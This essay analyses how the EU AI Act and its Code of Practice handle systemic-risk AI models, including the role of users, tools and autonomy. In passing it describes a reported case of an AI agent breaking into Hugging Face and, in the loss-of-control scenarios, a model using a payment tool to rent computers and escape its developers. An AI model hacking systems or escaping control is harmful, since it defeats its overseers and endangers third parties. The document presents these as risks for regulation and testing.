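# How the EU's rules on systemic-risk AI models take account of users, tools and integration

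## Models, systems and systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern products and how people use them. The Act bans a few practices outright and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as biometric identification. Chapter V instead covers the large, versatile models on which many products run, and it applies to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as makers of models. Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" must also, among other things, test the models and assess what harm they could cause across the Union.

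Two kinds of facts affect which models the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk and what their providers must assess. Some concern the model itself, such as how much computation was used to train it. Others concern how it is deployed, such as how many people use it, which tools it can operate and how autonomously it acts. The Act does not spell out how the two kinds relate.

### A model inside a product

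ChatGPT illustrates the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained component, made up of an architecture and a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. People can't converse with the model alone. The system, which they open in a browser or on a phone, combines it with a chat window and software that passes their words to the model and returns its answer. OpenAI can replace the model and keep the system. It can also sell access to the same model to other companies, whose products may look nothing like ChatGPT.

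Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and propose drawing the line between models and systems at roughly this point. They use ChatGPT to show why the line matters. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned the service over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added some disclosures. These changed the system, but any personal data that GPT-3.5 had absorbed may well have remained in the model.

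The Act's own definitions are looser. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can go into many kinds of downstream product. There is no definition of a plain "AI model". (The gap is common: Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in their material, against 43 for "AI model" and its relatives.)

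As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model of that size that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, because it does one narrow task. The Commission also treats anything a provider does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. A "model" therefore includes its later versions and continues through the years in which people use it.

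A company's duties depend on this distinction. The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

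The Act's duties for AI systems fall on whoever supplies the finished product, and some fall on organisations that use it. For instance, chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and suppliers of high-risk systems will have to meet a long list of requirements.

When OpenAI offers ChatGPT, it is both a model provider and a system provider. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model that its maker builds into its own product counts as being on the market, and the model duties apply on top of the system duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). If a travel company builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI keeps the model duties and the travel company, as a "downstream provider", takes on the system duties. If the travel company also retrains the model, it becomes a model provider itself only if the retraining uses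 more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to them. The definitions behind these phrases carry much of the later argument. High-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models of this kind have been recorded as able to do. Article 3(65) then builds systemic risk out of several parts:

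- It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the line of companies that runs from a model's developer to its users.

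In the definition of systemic risk, capability comes first and reach comes later, as one way the impact can arise. The "their" in "their reach" most naturally refers to the models, though grammatically it could also refer to the capabilities.

Because "most advanced" is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The European Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but a provider can estimate it fairly easily and, more importantly, early. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or after it becomes clear that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before a large training run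 starts, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate then and to report the figure to two significant digits. A company that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models despite its training compute. The European Commission accepts this argument in principle, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and any other information that bears on capability, such as architecture, training techniques and "expected tool use". It therefore considers the tools a model is expected to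 use even when it is assessing only the model's capabilities.

The Commission also treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so a model at the frontier in one year may fall well short of it two years later.

A provider could in theory argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether installed or planned, as support for this argument. It treats them as part of the duties that apply once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. It is less clear what the Commission would accept. For example, its passage on rebuttal neither accepts nor excludes the argument that hardly anyone uses the model.

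The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the objection, and they end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted it. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it does not meet the compute threshold. It can start the process on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. It then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of business and end users. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. The provider may ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation, and must give reasons that are "objective, detailed and new".

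### The duties in Article 55

For models in the class, *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four groups of duties to those in Article 53. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess the systemic risks that the model could pose at the level of the Union, together with the sources of those risks, and mitigate them, whether they come from the model's development, its release on the market or its use;
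- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against cyberattack.

The evaluation and security duties concern the model itself, while the risk-assessment and reporting duties also cover what happens outside it. Risk assessment includes how customers use the model, often inside products that its provider has never seen. The European Commission adds that providers must carry out this assessment continuously over the model's whole life, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. The reporting duty also falls on the model's provider, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, which another company may be running, that leads directly or indirectly to death, serious damage or another listed harm.

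### Who makes the rules and who applies them

Only the Act itself binds companies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, passed it and can change it. They amended it with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments did not change the two routes into the systemic-risk class.

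The Guidelines, which the European Commission issued in July 2025, rank below the Act. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, and they state that they do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that disagrees with the Commission's reading can challenge it there, but risks being fined in the meantime if its own reading is wrong.

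The Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder, in *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), quoted xAI's complaint that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta has not signed any of the Code, as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

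The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Companies that have not signed the Code have to prove compliance by other means, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that they can expect more requests for information. Still, the Code's legal effect is modest. Once formal European standards exist, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply, but the amending law of 2026 confirms that codes of practice do not create this presumption.

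A measure in the Code is good evidence of what the Commission will accept, and the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But if the Code included a duty to study how a model behaves inside other companies' products, and that duty had no basis in Article 55, a company that had not signed the Code could fairly answer that the law does not require it.

The AI Office, which is legally a function of the Commission, does the daily work of supervision. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its safety team. Through the Office, the Commission has exclusive power over the providers of general-purpose models, but it shares supervision of AI systems with national authorities. Since the 2026 amendments, the Office alone has supervised most systems whose supplier, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model,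 as well as those that form part of the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The Office would normally supervise ChatGPT as both model and system. For the travel company's assistant, it would supervise only the underlying model, and a national authority would supervise the assistant itself.

### Dates and fines

The rules for models apply earlier than most of the rules for systems, and the 2026 amendments widened the gap. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the dates for models, and the amending law gives those for high-risk systems.

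| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as biometrics |
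| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers |

During the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That leniency ended in August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary, and require a provider to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, an option Christoph compares with EU competition law.

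Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The same limit applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model; the lower ceiling of 1% that Christoph describes for them is not in Article 101. The fine applies to intentional or negligent breaches, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise it.

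### Where deployment comes in

Chapter V regulates models and places its duties on their providers, but much of the evidence for systemic risk concerns how a model is distributed and used. Recital 111, reproduced in *Chapter V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, describes a model as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which reads as though reach alone could be enough. The same recital, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the number of business and end users and the model's level of autonomy among the grounds for designation. Both can change after training, because a model gains users when companies sell it, and how much it does unsupervised depends heavily on the product around it.

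The recital also says that people may come to understand a model's full range of capabilities only after its release, when organisations start to work with it, which complicates any clean split between models and systems. In July 2026 Soares reported that an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. An agent is a model with tools and some freedom to act, so both the model and its set-up matter to an account of what went wrong. A developer can test a model before release and can also test its own set-ups, but it may know little about the set-ups that other companies build, and perhaps nothing about the models its own will interact with there.

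Readers interpret the Act's treatment of users, tools and integration in three ways. Some start from the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and conclude that systemic risk depends on what the model can do, with users and tools serving at most as evidence of those capabilities or as grounds for classification. Others stress "reach" and "use", and conclude that a provider must assess how its model will work once people have built it into products and made it available to the public. Still others consider interactions between different companies' models, and conclude that the Act makes no one responsible for assessing the resulting risk.

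## The view that systemic risk is a matter of the model's capabilities

Article 3(65) describes a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the narrowest reading of the Act rests on those words. If a chatbot with 100 million users gives many of them wrong tax advice, the harm may be widespread, but an older and weaker model with the same users would have made much the same mistakes. On this reading, the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, so the provider doesn't have to treat it as systemic, however many users the chatbot has. The risk from a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is specific to advanced capabilities, because weaker models can't do that. The number of users and the model's tools would affect only the size of that risk.

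The European Commission takes much the same view in its Guidelines, which paraphrase the definition to say that systemic risks are "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". By that wording, a weaker model cannot pose such a risk simply because it is popular, although the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model under Annex XIII.

### What "specific" could mean

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three ways to understand the word "specific". If "risk" means a whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly anything qualifies, since older models help with cyberattacks too. If a risk only has to arise from abilities that the most advanced models have, even ones that weaker models share, then ordinary text generation counts and almost everything qualifies, including large-scale discrimination.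 On the third reading, a risk is specific if its level, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity, is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for weaker ones.

The three scholars conclude that the reading by degree prevails. It fits the Act's general definition of risk and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. Article 51 also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if the term covered abilities that every model has. Their conclusion is good evidence for this reading because they dislike the result. They call the link to the most advanced models a conceptual error and point to "nudification", the production of fake nude pictures of real people, which is already done with image models far less advanced than the leading ones. They also object that a model can drop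 out of the class because rivals have overtaken it, even though its own risks and uses haven't changed.

Simple arithmetic shows why the reading by degree is strong. Let *a* be the expected harm per user from an advanced model, *b* the expected harm per user from a weaker model in the same product, and *N* the number of users. The advanced capabilities add *N* × (*a* − *b*) in expected harm, which is zero when *a* and *b* are equal, however many users there are.

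The same arithmetic exposes two weak points. First, when *a* is only slightly larger than *b*, the added harm may be trivial with 10,000 users and significant with 100 million, so reach can decide whether a risk counts after all. Second, *a* and *b* both depend on the product. Two models confined to a chat window may be about equally harmless to a company's network, but if both get a command line, perhaps only the stronger one can break in. That difference comes from capability, but it appears only once the models have the tools. So the claim that deployment cannot create a systemic risk is true only of deployment on its own, and a provider who accepts the capability reading still has to know something about deployment to apply it.

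Critics of this reading would rather count all the harm, *N* × *a*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, took this position when the third draft of the Code confined assessment to risks that strictly emerge from high-impact capabilities. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that these models will amplify existing risks through their unprecedented scale as well as their new capabilities. It also objects that the draft left out harms to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, that the Act mentions in Recital 110. The policy case for counting all the harm is strong, but this approach is hard to reconcile with the word "specific" in Article 3(65). The wording is not conclusive, though, and Karathanasis's legal commentary, *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds that the definition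 leaves room for confusion about the source of the risk.

Even on the capability reading, Hacker and colleagues treat high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, because the definition also requires a significant impact and the potential to spread across the value chain.

### Control, visibility and timing

Model developers have defended the capability reading mostly on practical grounds. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of them objected to a proposed duty to document "model reach", arguing that it "conflates user volume with model-specific risk". They pointed out that a developer often cannot see the data of its business customers. They also rejected a measure that would have required them to use licence terms to ensure that other companies evaluate the systems those companies build. They considered this impractical in general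 and impossible for open-source models.

Two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register go further. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* calls for removing any duty to evaluate a model for every relevant deployment scenario, existing or future. It would confine the Code to practices that companies can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* applies the definition to harmful manipulation, which it calls "not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities". It argues that manipulative behaviour mostly comes from features that a company adds when it builds the model into a product, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative systems.

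The drafters accepted some of this. They kept harmful manipulation on the final list of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and cyber offence. They dropped large-scale discrimination, which was on the second draft's list and which the joint position paper had attacked in nearly the same words. A signatory may still identify it as a systemic risk through the Code's general procedure.

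These papers are lobbying, and their sponsors wanted lighter duties. Their point about visibility is still fair where a model runs inside another company's software or on a computer that its developer never sees. It is much weaker where the developer runs the chatbot or agent itself. It also doesn't fully support the companies' position. If a provider can't find out how many people use its model through a reseller, that is a reason not to make it report the number, but the number may still affect the risk.

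The timing of the obligations gives this reading better support. A provider may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training a model, when there are no users to count. A signatory must then settle its Framework, the general plan for managing systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release, and must complete a full risk assessment before release. Recital 111, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. Legislators evidently believed that a regulator could infer the risk from tests of the model before anyone had used it. But a company usually knows before launch whether it will sell a chat window or an agent with a web browser, and the Commission already asks about expected tool use when a provider contests its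 classification. The need for an early test is therefore a good reason to leave out user numbers but not to ignore tools.

### Five to fifteen providers

The nine chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also put capabilities at the centre of the definition. In a statement issued with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Their legal reason was the definition's "core component", which requires the risk to be specific to capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.

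They feared that the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations would soon defeat that aim, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They therefore asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. They also asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". According to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the chairs had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26.

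Their statement is mainly about which companies the duties should cover. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, fewer companies would have to assess systemic risk, but each would have just as much to assess. The same nine people also made deployment part of the assessment. Appendix 1.3 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) lists potential sources of systemic risk, including a model's access to tools, its degree of autonomy, its release strategy, and how many business and end users it has. The chapter's preamble adds a principle of contextual assessment, which extends to software that others may foreseeably build the model into. The chairs came closest to narrowing the assessment itself when they asked for enforcement only on frontier risks. But a risk can be specific to frontier capabilities and still depend heavily on the model's tools, as the command-line example shows.

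The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that it would brief national governments that September on plans for a change, and that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure to spare their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by MLex, that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Until the threshold changes, the capability reading matters most to companies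 whose models are above it but well behind the frontier, because that reading is their best argument for getting their models out of the systemic-risk class.

### Where the Code puts capabilities first

Some parts of the Code's assessment do lean towards the capability reading. Appendix 1.2 separates the "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk from those that merely contribute. Being specific to high-impact capabilities is essential. Growing with the model's reach only contributes, as do speed and irreversibility. (Growing with the model's capabilities is on the contributing list too, which sits a little awkwardly with the reading by degree.)

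The clearest example is Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a signatory sets "tiers", or levels of risk. One tier for biological weapons might be that the model substantially helps a novice produce a known pathogen. Signatories must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add its propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The Framework then describes which safeguards each tier requires. A signatory can use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four on the compulsory list.

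Two companies with equally capable models can therefore put those models in the same tier, even if one model has a thousand users and the other a hundred million. Either company could account for deployment by including risk estimates in its tiers, because the probability of harm depends on who can use the model and for what. This part of the measure does not require the estimates.

But the tiers don't determine whether the company may go ahead. It must justify how it uses them to reach a decision, take into account everything it has learned in identifying and analysing the risk, and leave a safety margin for possible changes, including changes in the sources of risk. Those sources include tools and user numbers, so a company that looked only at its capability tier would not comply with Measure 4.1.

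The security rules contain a purer capability test. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a more capable one is free. A model's user numbers and tools do not affect whether it is exempt.

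Appendix 2 extends the idea of comparison to safety. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the signatory must know it well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models. For that risk, the signatory then doesn't have to appoint outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the regular six-monthly update of the Model Report, its risk assessment for that model. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk gave the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, and said that once it has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe and has applied similar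 safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the status:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The signatory knows of no difference in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that there is one.

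The list in the last condition omits affordances, the Code's term for what a model's set-up lets it do. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in affordances, such as access to additional tools, is a reason to update the Model Report, and Appendix 2.1 includes affordances among the things a signatory must know about the reference model. Because the Code uses the term in these places, a lawyer for a model provider could reasonably argue that its omission from the comparison was deliberate.

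### A weaker model with a computer to control

A hypothetical company sells a strong model, A, only through a chat window. It has assessed A fully for cyber offence and found the risk acceptable. It now wants to release B, a smaller and weaker model, as an agent with full control of a computer, able to read the screen, type and run commands without human approval. The company has trained both models to refuse the same requests, and their propensities are alike. A could explain to a criminal how to exploit a security flaw, but the criminal would have to carry out the attack. B is less capable, but it could try a long list of known attacks on thousands of machines overnight.

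If the company compared only capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations, B would qualify as similarly safe. Outside evaluators would then not have to test its hacking skills, even though only B can actually hack something.

The rest of Appendix 2.2 prevents this. An agent that breaks into computers by itself is a materially different scenario from a chatbot that gives advice, so B fails the condition on scenarios. B's control of a computer is also a reasonable ground to believe that the risk is higher, which triggers the catch-all at the end of the last condition. The Code's glossary weakens the argument from omission, because it counts "similarly safe or safer" models among "similar models", a term that presupposes materially similar affordances. B would therefore need its own outside evaluation for cyber offence. It might still count as similarly safe or safer for another risk, such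 as biological weapons, if control of a computer made no difference there.

The omission still affects how a company works. It has to run benchmarks to look for differences in capability, but it has to consider differences in tools only if it can reasonably foresee them. A company that wants to save money on evaluators has no incentive to think hard about what those might be.

The benchmarks bring in deployment as well, because scores depend on the tools a model has during the test. Here are some invented results for A and B on 100 hacking exercises:

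| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| A (stronger, sold as a chatbot) | 40 | 70 |
| B (weaker, sold as an agent) | 25 | 55 |

When both models have the same equipment, B solves 55 exercises to A's 70. When the company tests each model as it sells it, B solves 55 to A's 40 and fails the benchmark condition. The Code doesn't make clear which comparison counts. Its testing rules call on signatories to adapt tools so that a test brings out a model's full abilities, which suggests comparing 55 with 70. But under its glossary, versions with different tools are different versions of a model, and "model" in a comparison means a single version, which suggests comparing 55 with 40.

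A defender of the capability reading can accept that scores depend on tools and define a model's capability as the most it can do with the best equipment anyone could give it. On this account, the company should have tested A with tools even though it sells A without them, and should have judged the risk at 70. B, at 55, would then fall within a level of risk the company had already dealt with. But this argument works only if the company did accept the risk at 70. If it accepted the risk because A could do nothing outside a chat window, its reasons don't apply to B.

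## The view that providers must assess how their models will be used and integrated

The capability reading starts from the definition of systemic risk, while a broader reading starts from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources. This duty covers a model's release and use as well as its development. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* prints the text beside the recitals that explain it, and the wording favours the broader reading.

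The word "use" is unqualified, so it covers use by customers and the public as well as by the provider. Nearly everyone who uses a model does so through a product such as a chatbot, coding assistant or search engine, so a provider that ignored these products would have almost no use to assess.

Article 55(1)(a) already requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, so Article 55(1)(b) would also add little if testing the model were enough to comply with it. Point (b) presumably requires more, and its wording refers to how a model reaches the market and how people use it.

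The Act does not define a "source" of risk. The closest it comes is a passage on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page about what makes systemic risks larger or smaller. These risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on factors such as how autonomously the model acts, which tools it has, how the provider releases and distributes it, and whether someone could remove its guardrails. The recital also lists "the effects of interaction and tool use", such as the control of physical systems, among the concerns that international approaches have identified. A provider settles many of these factors after training, when it decides what to sell and to whom.

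Under Recital 114, the duties apply whether the provider supplies the model on its own or inside a system or product. The recital also expects providers to monitor their models after release and to cooperate with other companies along the value chain. Both expectations would make little sense if the assessment ended at release.

None of this is conclusive. Recitals help a court interpret the Act but can't create a duty. Recital 110 describes what influences systemic risk but contains no instruction to measure it. The phrase about models inside products shows that the duties continue after integration, but it doesn't quite establish a duty to study the integration. The binding words are "use" and "sources", and the recitals matter because they suggest that legislators had tools, autonomy and distribution in mind when they chose those words.

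Supporters of the broader reading must still account for the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". They can argue that Article 3(65) determines which risks count as systemic, while Article 55(1)(b) determines what a provider must examine when assessing them. On this reading, a model's skill at breaking into computers makes the cyber risk systemic, but the size of that risk depends on whether the model has access to a command line and who is giving it instructions. The limits in the definition still apply. If an assistant books the wrong hotel for thousands of people, that is a product problem, and it becomes a systemic risk only if frontier capabilities make the harm significantly worse and the harm matters at the level of the Union.

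### A chapter about models that takes in systems

The preamble to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice* contains a "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation", whose two sentences seem to conflict. In one, signatories recognise that the chapter is only relevant for providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". In the other, they recognise that risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that people may build the model into, and the computing resources available at inference time (when the trained model is running).

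The sentences are compatible because one is about which companies have duties and the other is about what those companies must consider. A travel company that builds a booking assistant on another company's model has no commitments under the chapter. The company that made the model does, and it must consider uses such as booking assistants when it assesses what its model could do.

The drafters included these facts because they change the model's effects, "for example by affecting the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations". A provider's own chatbot might pass every answer through a second program that blocks instructions for making weapons. If the provider also sells access to the model through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests, a customer's product may lack that filter. A risk assessment that relied on the filter would then be wrong about the customer's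 product.

A preamble is weaker than the measures that follow it, and signatories only "recognise" that the assessment "should" include these things. But they also accept that all the measures must serve the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the preamble will influence doubtful cases. It can also favour a narrower assessment, because signatories must read unclear parts of Appendix 1 in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which reintroduces the word "specific". But under a precautionary principle in the same preamble, signatories take account of expected growth in users, projected from current adoption rates, when they identify systemic risks.

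### A browser, a payment tool and five hours

Suppose a signatory sells a chat assistant that runs on its own systemic-risk model. It now wants to connect the model to a web browser and a payment tool, and to let it work on one task for up to five hours instead of thirty minutes. The company doesn't retrain the model, so someone who looked only at its parameters would find nothing new to assess.

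The Code's glossary rules out that approach. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced and the widely used ones. A version with different tools is still a version of the same model. The company therefore has no new model to notify, but its assessment of the existing model should cover the assistant with the browser.

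How a model is deployed already affects when the company has to test it. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run quick "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points and can define them by affordances, user access or computing power at inference, as well as by time or training compute. A sensible company would have set a trigger point that this update reaches. Because the update is also a deliberate change that the company plans to sell, it needs a full assessment before release.

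The full assessment begins with Measure 2.1. The company lists risks that could stem from the model, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. Appendix 1.3 offers 37 possible sources, in three lists:

- A *capability* is something the model can do, such as planning and carrying out a long series of steps. The list has 14 entries, from offensive cyber skills to automating AI research.
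- A *propensity* is something the model tends to do, such as making up an answer when it doesn't know one. The 10 entries include discriminatory bias and disregard for legal duties.
- An *affordance* is something the model's set-up lets it do, such as spending money because it has access to a payment tool. The list also covers other features of the model and its surroundings, 13 entries in all.

Tools appear in two of the lists, because the ability to use tools is a capability and access to them is an affordance. The model in the example has not been retrained, so it could probably operate a browser before it was given one. Its access to computing power has also changed, and so has the level of human oversight if nobody watches for five hours. Its propensities may be the same, but they matter more now. For example, a tendency to guess when unsure is a nuisance in a chat window but can lose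 someone money when the model has a payment tool.

At this step, the company needs to know which tools and how much computing power the model will have, how much human approval will be required, and how the model will reach customers. It also needs some idea of how many businesses and people will use the model, because the third list covers the end users of any system that contains it, including other companies' systems. That list also covers interactions with other AI models, which raise separate problems of responsibility. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that providers must examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, such as its propensities and affordances.

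Companies have good reason to consider tools even for the four compulsory risks, which include cyber offence and loss of control. Measure 2.1 uses the lists of risk sources to identify systemic risks, but these four go on a company's list automatically, so the company doesn't strictly need Appendix 1.3 to identify them. A company that wanted to do less could use this as a reason to ignore tools. However, later measures require it to test affordances and to allow for changes in risk sources when it sets its safety margin, and both requirements apply to the compulsory risks.

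Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios describing how each systemic risk might come about, in whatever number and detail is appropriate. In the old assistant's scenarios for cyber offence, a criminal would probably ask for advice, then rent a server, register a fake website and carry out the attack. With the new tools, the assistant could rent the server and register the website itself. The scenarios for loss of control change even more, because a model that escapes its developers' control needs somewhere to run, and one that can make payments can rent computers. How plausible this is depends on whether a person approves each payment, how much the assistant may spend and whether it can open accounts in a false name.

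### Testing the model as people will use it

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 governs how hard testers must try to bring out the full range of what a model can do. This technical work is called "elicitation". Testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or better scaffolding, which is the software that passes a model its instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results.

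Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards. Testers must match what the relevant misusers, such as a criminal group, could get out of the model. They must also match its "expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. The company in the example would therefore have to test the model with a browser, a dummy payment account and five hours to work, because a test in a bare chat window would not be enough.

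The extra time can raise the model's chance of success. Suppose the model breaks into a practice network in 5% of its half-hour attempts. In five hours it can make ten attempts, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent. The model may repeat one mistake ten times or learn from each failure, and some attacks may need more than half an hour to work. The true figure could be well below or well above 40%, so the company has to run the longer test to find it.

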